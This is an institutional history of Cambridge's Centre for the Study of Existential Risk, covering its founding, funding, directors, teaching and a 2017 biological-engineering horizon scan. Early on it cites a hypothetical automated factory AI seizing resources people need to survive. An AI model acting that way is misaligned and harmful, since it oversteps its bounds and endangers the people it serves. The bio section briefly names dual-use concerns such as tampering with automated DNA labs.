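# Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2017 and its work on AI

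## What the centre is and how it stood in 2017

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge research group that studies threats that could end human civilisation or the human species, and looks for ways to make those outcomes less likely. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. CSER's *About us* page lists four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an AI research centre that CSER helped to launch.

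AI has always been one of several subjects at the centre. People who care mainly about AI therefore have reason to ask whether the other subjects helped the centre's AI work or crowded it out. The answer depends partly on what the founders set out to do.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. When the journalist Richard Sergay asked for a definition in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, first gave the example of an asteroid impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. A nuclear war could also qualify if the survivors had little hope of rebuilding civilisation.

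Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers very large loss of life or collapse on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, the centre's submission to a House of Lords committee, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues cited a threshold of a tenth of the world's population killed, or ten million deaths on looser definitions. The Black Death was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered.

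Global systemic risk comes from the links between systems such as food, finance, health and energy, which let a failure in one spread to the others. At a panel that the centre's staff wrote up in *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), Rees gave the example of how much worse Covid-19 would have been if the internet had also crashed.

AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend and on preventing serious accidents. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) described a common worry that an automated furniture factory might raise its output by seizing resources people need to survive. A safety researcher would try to design the factory's software so that it never does this, while a governance researcher would ask who may switch the factory on and who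 has to inspect it first. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group working on the same kinds of risk, made much the same distinction in their *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* but called the second field "AI strategy".

### A taxi in Copenhagen

In 2011 Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, as Hebden recounted in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). Price asked what Tallinn did these days. Tallinn was spending much of his time persuading people to pay attention to the dangers of AI, and thought his own chance of dying in an AI accident was as high as his chance of dying of cancer or heart disease. (He was not always that pessimistic, Price added later.)

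A decade later, the centre's anniversary account recast the conversation as one about global catastrophic risk. Price's own account mentions only AI. It dates from about eighteen months after the ride, so it is the better evidence.

Price was moving to Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. He already knew Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) had warned that humanity's technology might threaten its survival. Rees's work on such threats focused mostly on biotechnology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up the centre.

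The lecture was most likely the one Tallinn gave on 1 February 2012, which Loveless (2012) reported in *The Intelligence Stairway*. Tallinn described a series of agents that had each controlled the Earth's future until something they produced replaced them. Humans were the latest, and artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad abilities rather than skill at one task) could be next. Tallinn suspected it would arrive by accident, through a bug in somebody's program, and wanted regulation to prevent such accidents.

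Rees came with a different purpose. He had long pressed Cambridge to engage with large policy questions, because he thought a leading science university could convene experts and bring rigour to government decisions. In Hebden's interview, he asked for "more and better-directed technology", and he did not want to slow technology down.

Price worried that serious researchers would ignore real dangers because the subject sounded like science fiction. The founders filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, and Price said the aim was to counter "any perception of flakiness".

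Tallinn recalled in 2021 that the three founders had held different visions for the centre: strong links to the UK government, greater impact for the topic in the world, and in-depth academic research. These visions are not attributed to individual founders in the anniversary account. Rees's record fits the first fairly well, but the other two could belong to either Price or Tallinn.

### The risks the founders named

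The University of Cambridge announced the project on 25 November 2012 in an article that named biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as sources of possible "extinction-level" risk. The founders' statement, which the Long Now Foundation quoted in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, listed the same four, but paired biotechnology with "artificial life".

Most of the university's article, however, dealt with AI. It opened with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. It then gave Price's comparison between humans facing a superior intelligence and gorillas facing humans. Price pointed out that people are driving gorillas towards extinction without any hostility, simply by controlling the places where gorillas live. The press also emphasised AI. *Cambridge to study technology's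 risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), a wire story from the same day, opened with the question of whether computers might take over the world. A newspaper reader in 2012 could easily have concluded that the new centre would be mainly about AI.

Two months later Price explained that by existential risks the founders meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. These included AI, engineered organisms and climate change. The focus excluded asteroids and volcanoes, which scientists had studied comparatively well and which were arguably smaller threats. Price also mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria far more than AI, and treated the disagreement as normal among people in the field.

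Hebden credited Rees's influence for the centre's breadth, and added geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, to the early topics. Another early list, in *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, slides from around 2014 by the Harvard researcher Victoria Krakovna, included "systemic risks and fragile networks". Systemic risk was therefore a slight, early extension of the 2012 list, which already covered biology and climate. Because the stated mandate included subjects other than AI, any argument that the centre later drifted away from AI has to be based on how it divided its staff and publications among risks.

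### A centre without premises

When Cambridge announced the centre, it had no premises, research staff or long-term funding. Price asked the Future of Humanity Institute for help with joint funding bids. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of that institute's daily work, became the Cambridge centre's acting manager, and a seed donation from Tallinn paid for part of his time. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities served as the new centre's host department and provided some administrative help.

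The first bid, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", went to the European Research Council in January 2013. Price, Rees, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's director, put their names to it. It would have paid for a five-year programme. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the amount as around £5 million, enough for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. The bid passed the first two rounds but failed at a very late stage. An application to the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed.

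Ó hÉigeartaigh said that reviewers had ranked the European proposal very highly, but that it was rejected because it asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. Applicants tend to explain rejections in ways that favour themselves, but the centre's first large grant did then come from a private foundation, which fits his explanation.

In the meantime the centre ran on small sums. By April 2014 it had received £60,000 from Tallinn and a further £24,000, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. It had also been promised £50,000 a year for three years, £20,000 a year less than the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. Beckstead, who worked for the Oxford institute and warned readers that this might bias him, wrote that the centre's top priority was finding money for research.

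A year later the centre still had no physical premises, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough for three researchers. He told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university hands over money once famous names have set up a centre. The centre had begun holding events, however, and its monthly seminar series opened in March 2015 with a debate between the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biologist Derek Smith about experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Lipsitch calculated that one laboratory doing such work for one year would cause at least 2,000 deaths in expectation. Smith replied that the knowledge was essential for preparing for a natural pandemic.

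### Puerto Rico and a second home for AI

The centre's early influence on AI came largely through other institutions. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Thousands of people then signed an open letter backing research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says it "helped organise" the conference. That modest wording seems right, because the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) calls a later meeting, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, "our sequel" to Puerto Rico, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also described the 2015 conference as the institute's.

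In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded nearly $7 million in research grants, with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The Future of Humanity Institute and the centre jointly received the largest award, £1 million, for policy and technical research on machine intelligence, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

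In December the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, made a far bigger grant of £10 million over ten years for CFI, based on a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues had developed at the centre. CFI opened in October 2016 with Price as director, the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy, and partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that CFI would have a broader remit than the centre's "focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence". It would also cover nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and questions about what kinds of intelligence there are.

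The centre and CFI now both did AI research in Cambridge and had some people in common, but CFI, the newer of the two, was better placed to hire. In the summer of 2016 CFI planned to recruit five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge, in fields that included technical AI safety and AI policy. The centre was considering one AI post, if it could find the right candidate. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) expected to develop further AI safety projects "under the CFI umbrella".

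This complicates any later count of the centre's AI work. Counting only work by people on its payroll would miss AI research that its staff had brought to Cambridge, but adding all of CFI's work would make the count too high, because much of CFI's remit had little to do with catastrophe.

### Staff, projects and money in 2017

The centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh's update that summer gave the subjects of the research team that would carry it into 2017:

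| Researcher | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Classifying global catastrophic risks |
| Yang Liu | Decision theory and its bearing on advanced AI |
| Bonnie Wintle | Horizon scans to spot possible catastrophes early |
| Catherine Rhodes | Biological risk and biotechnology governance |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | Law, governance and catastrophic risk |
| Simon Beard | Population ethics and future generations |
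| Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
| Tatsuya Amano (from September 2016) | Catastrophic environmental risk |

Haydn Belfield joined the centre as academic project manager in January 2017, according to the dates in the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research.

Only one of the eight researchers, Liu, had AI as a main subject, and even Liu's work was in decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, and not directly about AI systems. Liu and Price asked, for instance, whether an agent can assign a probability to its own action while still deciding what to do. Wintle's horizon scans, in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging issues, could apply to any technology, and so could Avin's classification.

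An outside estimate from the end of 2017 put the centre's budget at around £750,000 a year, with a bit less than half going to AI risk. That share is hard to reconcile with the table. Part of the gap may be because Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh both gave time to AI, as did some colleagues listed under other subjects. Neither figure is exact, but both suggest that AI took up less than half of the centre's effort before most of the growth in its other research.

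The centre's main grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page records an award of $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018. The grant was for working out how to manage extreme technological risks as a class. It paid for posts on how to value reducing extreme risks, on whether scientific culture suits long-term risk management, and on responsible innovation. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the first successful grants had leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, and he expected later ones to bring in more scientists and technology specialists. Most of the grants did not allow him to hire the administrators he badly needed.

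The centre's *CSER Quarterly Report April 2017* (2017) lists its first conference, held at Clare College in December 2016, and workshops on AI risk scenarios, biological risk, geoengineering and decision theory. It also records a new grant for work on biotechnology governance and a place on the front page of *Wired UK*. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, recalled that articles in *Wired* about "supermen saving the world" came out in her first week at the centre. They bore little resemblance to the discussions inside it, and she worried that outsiders would dismiss the centre's work as doom-mongering.

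The centre's staff and senior advisers published seventeen papers and a book between November 2017 and May 2018, according to its *Six Month Report* (2018). The report singled out publications on environmental governance, bioengineering and the malicious use of AI for press and policy interest.

CFI had ten years of funding, but the centre relied on fixed-term grants. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected these to run out in September 2018. By the end of 2017 the date had apparently moved to 2019, but the centre still had to find new funders to survive beyond it.

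## Directors, funders and the search for permanence, 2017 to 2026

The centre won its next large grant in March 2018, six months before its first Templeton award ended. The Isaac Newton Trust, which makes grants to Cambridge departments, gave it £668,145 over five years towards salaries, with Price as the named academic. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists thirteen other grants totalling about £424,000, less than the centre received alone.

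Over five years, though, the grant was worth about £134,000 a year, less than a fifth of the centre's estimated budget at the end of 2017. The trust also expected most recipients to find matching money, usually from outside. In *Fundraising Success*, an open letter on behalf of the staff, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes reported that philanthropists and foundations had provided this money. With new grants and some renewals, the two expected to continue and expand the centre's research until 2024. They wrote that the centre had grown from a "start-up" into an established part of the university, which was optimistic because its funding was still temporary.

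Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded a second project, which Rees directed from December 2019 to November 2022, according to the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*. Its *Explore the projects we've funded* lists the grant as $1,606,435, about 40 per cent less than the first. The second grant started fourteen months after the first ended.

### Who led the centre

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes also announced in their letter that they had changed jobs. Price had been academic director while directing CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had run the centre day to day as executive director, and still had that title in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 interview in the magazine Vision. Rhodes, who researched biological risk, became executive director and took on a collaboration with a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took charge of AI: Futures and Responsibility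 (AI:FAR), a research programme that the centre and CFI run jointly.

The letter has no date, so the handover is hard to place exactly. It includes thanks to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body that started in 2019, so it cannot have been written before then. Its plans run from 2019 to 2024, which suggests that the handover came in 2019 or 2020. By the summer of 2021 the centre was also looking for a deputy for its executive director.

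CSER had eight researchers in 2016. Its advertisement for a deputy director, *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021), put the staff at about 30. The post was senior but funded for only three years, and the centre wanted someone to take over daily operations who had managed large budgets, preferably of millions a year.

By May 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh was running the centre again, as interim director. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over that July and, according to CSER, left in January 2025. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025.

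| Dates | Leader | Title | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017; end date unknown | Huw Price | Academic director | Philosophy |
| 2017 to about 2020 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | AI |
| About 2020 to mid-2021 or later | Catherine Rhodes | Executive director, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director | Biological risk |
| Start date unknown, to July 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | AI |
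| July 2023 to January 2025 | Matthew Connelly | Director | International history and state secrecy |
| From March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director | Nuclear weapons and political theory |

The last column alone understates AI's place at the centre after 2020, because Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's senior AI researcher, moved towards AI each time he gave up running it. The first time, he took on AI:FAR. When Connelly arrived, the centre announced that Ó hÉigeartaigh would concentrate more on AI governance and safety research. Having a director with another specialism gave him more time for AI.

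### A five-year post that lasted eighteen months

Connelly's job depended on money from the Future of Life Institute, a donor known mainly for its concern about AI. The institute's grant page *University of Cambridge* (July 2023) records $1 million for the centre. Its support over the previous year had allowed the centre to fund a full five-year position for its next director. According to the institute, the centre could not otherwise have recruited a director, let alone one of Connelly's standing.

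The institute did not break the sum down. Spread evenly over five years, $1 million is $200,000 a year, which could plausibly pay for a professor and the employer's contributions, with a little left over. Project grants seldom cover such costs, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had found with administrators, and a director's salary is even harder to charge to a single project.

Connelly was a historian, not an AI specialist. From 2009 to 2013 he had directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a research programme on planetary threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change (CSER, 2023). He then led History Lab, which uses data science to study what governments keep secret, particularly about intelligence, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. He had also worked for the US Department of Homeland Security on a team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure.

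Two of Connelly's books bear on the centre's subject. *Fatal Misconception* (2008), written when experts were again warning of famine, is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". It covers a catastrophe that many people predicted but that did not happen. *The Declassification Engine* (2023) argues that the American secrecy system cannot be trusted to protect information that really is dangerous. When he was appointed, Connelly was writing a history of how large institutions have predicted and prepared for the end of the world. Rees thought he could give "a major stimulus to CSER's wide-ranging work".

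In September 2024 the centre was advertising two new teaching posts, with Connelly as the contact for applicants' questions. Six weeks later it was advertising his job. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), Columbia had offered him the post of vice dean for AI initiatives, where he would work on the ethical and effective use of AI in research and education. He would stay on the centre's advisory board. This explanation is credible, even though employers rarely give awkward reasons for a departure in a job advertisement. Columbia University's *Connelly, Matthew* confirms that he holds the vice deanship and adds that he is a special adviser in the president's office.

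The centre offered his successor an interim post, initially for one year from 13 January 2025. The new director could work full-time or part-time, and could be on loan from another employer. The centre said the interim post would allow time to make the case for a permanent one. That case depended on the success of a new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience.

The university planned to admit the first MPhil students in October 2025. A director who started on time would have reached the end of the one-year contract about three months later, too soon for anyone to judge the degree. The university either expected to extend the contract or wanted to be free not to.

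Connelly had served less than a third of his five-year term. In the advertisement, the centre mentioned neither the Future of Life Institute nor the three and a half years left on the original term, so it is unclear what happened to the rest of the money. The institute may have tied the money to Connelly. The centre may have spent some of it on other things, or kept some back for a longer appointment later. The one-year offer is compatible with all of these, so it does not show that the donor withdrew.

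Cambridge had not made the directorship permanent, despite outside funding for five years. In a fuller version of the notice, dated 29 October in the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the director's duties included raising funds and leading the effort to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had helped to start the centre, had closed six months earlier.

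### The institute and the master's degree

By then the centre had been part of ITH for about a year. ITH belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, under which the Isaac Newton Trust had already listed the centre in 2018. The merger did change who makes decisions, and the centre's director now sits on ITH's executive board with the other directors. Hiring has also moved to ITH, at least on paper. The centre sought two assistant professors in 2024, but in 2026 ITH sought one "who will join" the centre.

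In *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024), the University of Cambridge advertised two posts for people to build the MPhil, which it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. It wanted two people with complementary backgrounds who could teach subjects such as risk assessment, the modelling of complex systems, and policy. They might come from international security, from work on the breakdown of global systems, or from the study of "future technological developments with transformative potential", which would include AI, although the advertisement did not name it. The university had four years of funding for the posts.

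Students on the MPhil get at least 48 hours of seminars, according to the University of Cambridge, including two core modules, Fundamentals and Frontiers of Global Risk and Resilience. They write an essay in each of the first two terms and then a dissertation. They get ten hours of individual supervision, six of them for the dissertation. The university expects graduates to be able to use the field's methods, judge the views of different disciplines, carry ideas between academia, government and industry, and build and take apart "engaging narratives about global risk".

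The first cohort had about 30 students from 14 countries and graduated in July 2026. Early that year, the University of Cambridge called the degree "popular" when it advertised a third assistant professorship. A university is unlikely to report poor recruitment in a job advertisement, but 30 students is a respectable number for a new and unusual degree. The new assistant professor could bring a subject the centre lacked or strengthen one it had. The post had funding for three years, one year less than the posts from 2024.

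Charlotte Hammer holds one of these teaching posts. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists her on its page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* as an assistant professor specialising in health security.

The centre also plans to offer a PhD. For now, the University of Cambridge tells MPhil students who want to continue that they can apply to do a doctorate with "a relevant Faculty". For example, a student who wanted to write a thesis on how a volcanic eruption might disrupt the world's food supply would need a geography or earth sciences department to take them. A PhD within the centre would let it keep such students and make it more like an ordinary university department.

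### Amadae and the endowed chair

Amadae's work covers nuclear war and security, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Her two earlier books, *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* and *Prisoners of Reason*, are about rational choice theory and game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on other people's choices. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her career but also lists her as a professor of international and global history. That was Connelly's title at Columbia, and the institute probably left it in by mistake when it replaced his entry.

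Before she came to Cambridge, Amadae helped lead a €2.75 million European project on goods that become more valuable as more people use them. Her part dealt with food and the climate, and her team designed a community cryptocurrency to track the wider benefits when shoppers choose sustainable products. She also helped run a series of opinion polls on Finnish defence policy while Finland was joining NATO.

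She and Avin, a researcher at the centre since its early days, had written a chapter on autonomy and machine learning in nuclear weapons systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Her next book is about "computational tyranny", her term for the growing enclosure of human communication and social life in digital media.

As director, Amadae has given nuclear weapons more prominence. In 2026 the centre and the University of Helsinki launched a free textbook and online course on them, described in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. AI matters here because it could make an existing danger worse. Amadae pointed out that leaders may have only about fifteen minutes to decide whether to launch, and might rely on AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. More generally, she argues that the centre should study risks together.

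Amadae was still director when the course came out, more than a year after she started, so the university must either have extended the one-year term or hired her on better terms than it had advertised. It is unclear whether the directorship is now permanent.

The centre gained one permanent post on paper. Carl Feinberg, an investor who made his fortune developing software for global markets, gave what the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls a "multi-million-dollar endowment" for a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. Feinberg, a friend of Rees, asked for Rees's name to be in the title. According to the university's *Spotlight on cultivation*, he began discussing the gift with Rees and Connelly during Connelly's short directorship, and continued with Amadae after she arrived in 2025.

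Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". Amadae called it a springboard and hoped that other donors would match it. They were right to treat it as a beginning, since funding one chair does not cover the costs of a research centre.

There is no sign that anyone holds the chair yet. In mid-2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Professor S. M. Amadae* listed her only as the centre's director. Universities often take a year or more to fill a new professorship, so the delay is not alarming. Cambridge could appoint Amadae, which would also settle the directorship, or bring in a second senior person.

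### The funders together

Two more funders appear in job advertisements from 2026. University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a post studying environmental risk, funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which had also supported the centre around 2020. University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a post with the Evidence Exchange, a programme to help civil servants and the public find and use research. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, pays for the programme.

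The centre's total funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is known only roughly. The EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective charity, puts it at over $200,000 by June 2022 on its reference page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

| Funder | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | Managing extreme technological risks |
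| Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Five years, awarded March 2018 | Salaries |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | Forecasting and managing global risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $200,000 | Total by June 2022 | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | Grant page July 2023 | Centre's work, including a five-year directorship |
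| Grantham Foundation | Unknown | From about 2020; one post runs to September 2028 | Environmental risk, in the case of that post |
| Hauser-Raspe Foundation, Blavatnik Family Foundation, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Ahren Innovation Capital and Luke Ding | Unknown | Thanked for support around 2020 | Unknown |
| UK Research and Innovation | Unknown | 2026 | Evidence Exchange |
| Carl Feinberg | Several million dollars; exact sum unknown | 2025 | Endowed professorship |

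Templeton gave about $4.35 million, the most of any funder whose total is public, but another funder could easily have given more, because many of the other sums are missing. The donors are also less separate than the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which got the money from Tallinn. Tallinn had paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time when the centre had no staff, so he was probably still helping to support it through both organisations.

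### How the money steers research

A project grant comes with a subject and an end date. The Grantham Foundation, for example, is funding a post until 30 September 2028 for someone with a doctorate in a technical field and a demonstrable interest in the global effects of environmental problems. The successful candidate is expected to develop interests beyond this specialism, but the centre could not give the salary to someone who wanted to study AI. A rise in the number of environmental researchers may only mean that an environmental foundation offered to pay for them.

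Taking a donor's money for climate research dilutes the centre's AI work less if the donor would never have paid for AI research, because the centre does not lose an AI post by accepting it. Extra projects still take up the time of directors and administrators. The centre's staff reasoned similarly after a climate report came out in January 2019. They gave the follow-up work lower priority than other projects, but considered taking it further if they found money that they could not have used for existential risk.

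Templeton's money had a subtler effect, because it went to the study of risks as a class. The first grant was for "extreme technological risk", and the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave AI and biotechnology as examples of emerging threats. The second was for "global risk", with pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples, and part of it was for modelling how such risks connect. AI therefore went from being one of two leading examples to one of three. The centre presumably wrote both proposals, so the change shows what its researchers wanted to do as well as what the foundation would fund.

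The second Templeton project was meant to build a community of people who would use the research, and the centre hired for communication and outreach. CSER's *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate In Communication and Outreach* lists funding for the post until 30 November 2022, the day the grant ended. People in fixed-term jobs have to start looking for the next one well before they finish, and a centre full of them will tend to choose projects that fit inside three years.

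Gifts usually come with fewer restrictions than project grants. In the early years Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, added to Tallinn's seed money. CSER spent their gifts on workshops, publicity and writing grant applications, which a project grant would probably not have covered. On its *Support us* page, CSER still asks donors to fund workshops, visiting experts, public events and postdoctoral researchers.

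The Future of Life Institute worries about AI, but it did not push the centre towards AI in any obvious way. It helped to pay for a director who was a historian, and in a summary it singled out for praise the centre's papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. It mentioned AI there only as one of several topics on which the centre had advised governments, along with pandemics and nuclear risk.

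Such donors can also exert influence by funding other organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its 2026 round, mostly from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It recommended grants to many AI organisations but none to the centre. It also recommended $329,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and more than half a million dollars for a group that plans how to feed people after a disaster, so the assessors did not rule out universities or work on other risks. The centre may not have applied, but if it did, one of its oldest sources of support has become less reliable.

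Teaching brings in money that is not tied to any particular risk, but the students need a course that covers many risks. This favours lecturers who can teach general methods, and the posts from 2024 and 2026 were mostly for such people. Teaching also takes up the time of the centre's researchers, who used to have few such duties. At ten hours each, 30 students need about 300 hours of individual supervision a year, in addition to seminars, marking and reading applications. In return, teaching gives the university a reason to keep the centre that does not depend on a donor's changing interests. It also gives the centre a supply of young researchers, some of whom will want to work on AI.

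An endowment gives a post the most freedom. The university invests the gift and spends only part of the return each year. As an illustration, if Feinberg had given $5 million and Cambridge spent 4 per cent of it annually, the chair would have $200,000 a year indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million would provide the same yearly sum for five years. The chair's title commits the professor to "global risk", which is broad enough to include AI, and Feinberg's own worries included floods, solar flares, pandemics and "AI run amok". He hoped the centre would continue its work and "maybe even expand its scope somewhat".

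The choice of the first professor will therefore matter more for the centre's AI work than the wording of the gift. The endowment will not protect anyone else's job. The Grantham money runs out in September 2028, and the money for the three assistant professorships will probably run out in 2029 unless the university renews it.

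## Research on biological risk

Martin Rees has worried about biotechnology since before the centre existed. He told Physics Today (2026) that an engineered pandemic was among his worst nightmares. He said that outsiders can detect somebody building a nuclear weapon, but "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen". He worried about how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance.

In 2016 the centre tried to forecast what laboratories would soon be able to do in biological engineering, the application of engineering ideas and techniques to living things. A government can attempt this kind of forecasting even if it cannot monitor every laboratory.

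### The 2017 horizon scan

For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues used a procedure that the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland had developed with others. It resembles the Delphi technique, in which experts score items anonymously, hear one another's reasons and then score again.

Each of the 27 participants, all based in the UK or the US, asked colleagues for ideas and then proposed between two and five issues. The organisers wanted proposals of roughly equal breadth, because a vague topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to score higher than a specific one but gives decision-makers little information. They sent participants an example at five levels of detail. Research that could be used for both good and harm was too broad, one American symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the rules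 for "gain-of-function" experiments, such as those that made bird flu spread between ferrets, were about right.

After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined how plausible it was, how new it was, and how much it might affect society over the next 20 years or so. They also noted whether they had heard of it before.

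Some participants mark more generously than others, so the organisers converted each mark to a z-score by subtracting that person's average mark and dividing by the standard deviation of their marks. For example, if one participant gives an issue 800 and averages 600, while another gives it 500 and averages 300, and both have a standard deviation of 100, both marks become a z-score of 2.

The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score, let participants keep a few that would have been cut, and reduced the list to 34. Each participant then investigated three or four of these, usually outside their own expertise. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed every issue and scored them all again in private. The top 20 became the final list, except that the group merged one issue into another and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it thought fell outside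 biological engineering.

The participants agreed little in the first round. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.15. Wintle and colleagues called this "substantial" and highly statistically significant, but significance only means that the agreement was unlikely to be pure chance. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. Because opinions differed so much, another 27 experts could easily have produced a rather different list. The final scores were so close together that the team chose not to rank the 20 issues.

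One of the 20 issues was the growth of military research. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) provided almost 60 per cent of American funding for synthetic biology in 2014. One of its programmes aimed to use insects to carry engineered viruses to crops to give the plants protective traits. Somebody else could use the same method to destroy crops. Wintle and colleagues also worried about a spiral in which a country preparing for an engineered weapon ends up creating the capability it feared, and its rivals respond.

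Another issue was the security of automated laboratories. In a "cloud lab", robots turn a digital sequence into DNA and put it into an organism, with less and less human oversight. An attacker who altered that sequence could trick researchers into making something harmful. Researchers at the University of Washington had already written a DNA sequence that attacked the software used to read it, by exploiting a weakness they had added to the software themselves.

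The third example, "platform technologies", is more hopeful. These are tests, drugs and vaccines built on a common base that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease. The participants put them among the issues that would matter most in more than ten years' time.

The list does not include Rees's scenario of a lone person in a lab. The participants left out extreme risks from small, malicious groups because bioengineers already discussed them widely. The procedure favoured novel issues, and Wintle and colleagues warned that the 20 issues were not necessarily the most important. Because a familiar danger may still be the worst, this method is an awkward fit for a centre concerned with catastrophe.

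### At the Biological Weapons Convention

The centre presented the scan at the 2017 meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Wintle and colleagues had argued that governments would need to check military biology programmes against the convention and several other treaties, and might have to renegotiate some of them.

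There is no sign that the presentation changed any government's position or any decision under the treaty. Planners turned a similar horizon scan, on Antarctic science, into roadmaps that national programmes used to guide their investment, but the convention was much harder to influence. Negotiators had tried to add declarations and inspections, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, still described the convention as having no meaningful means of verification.

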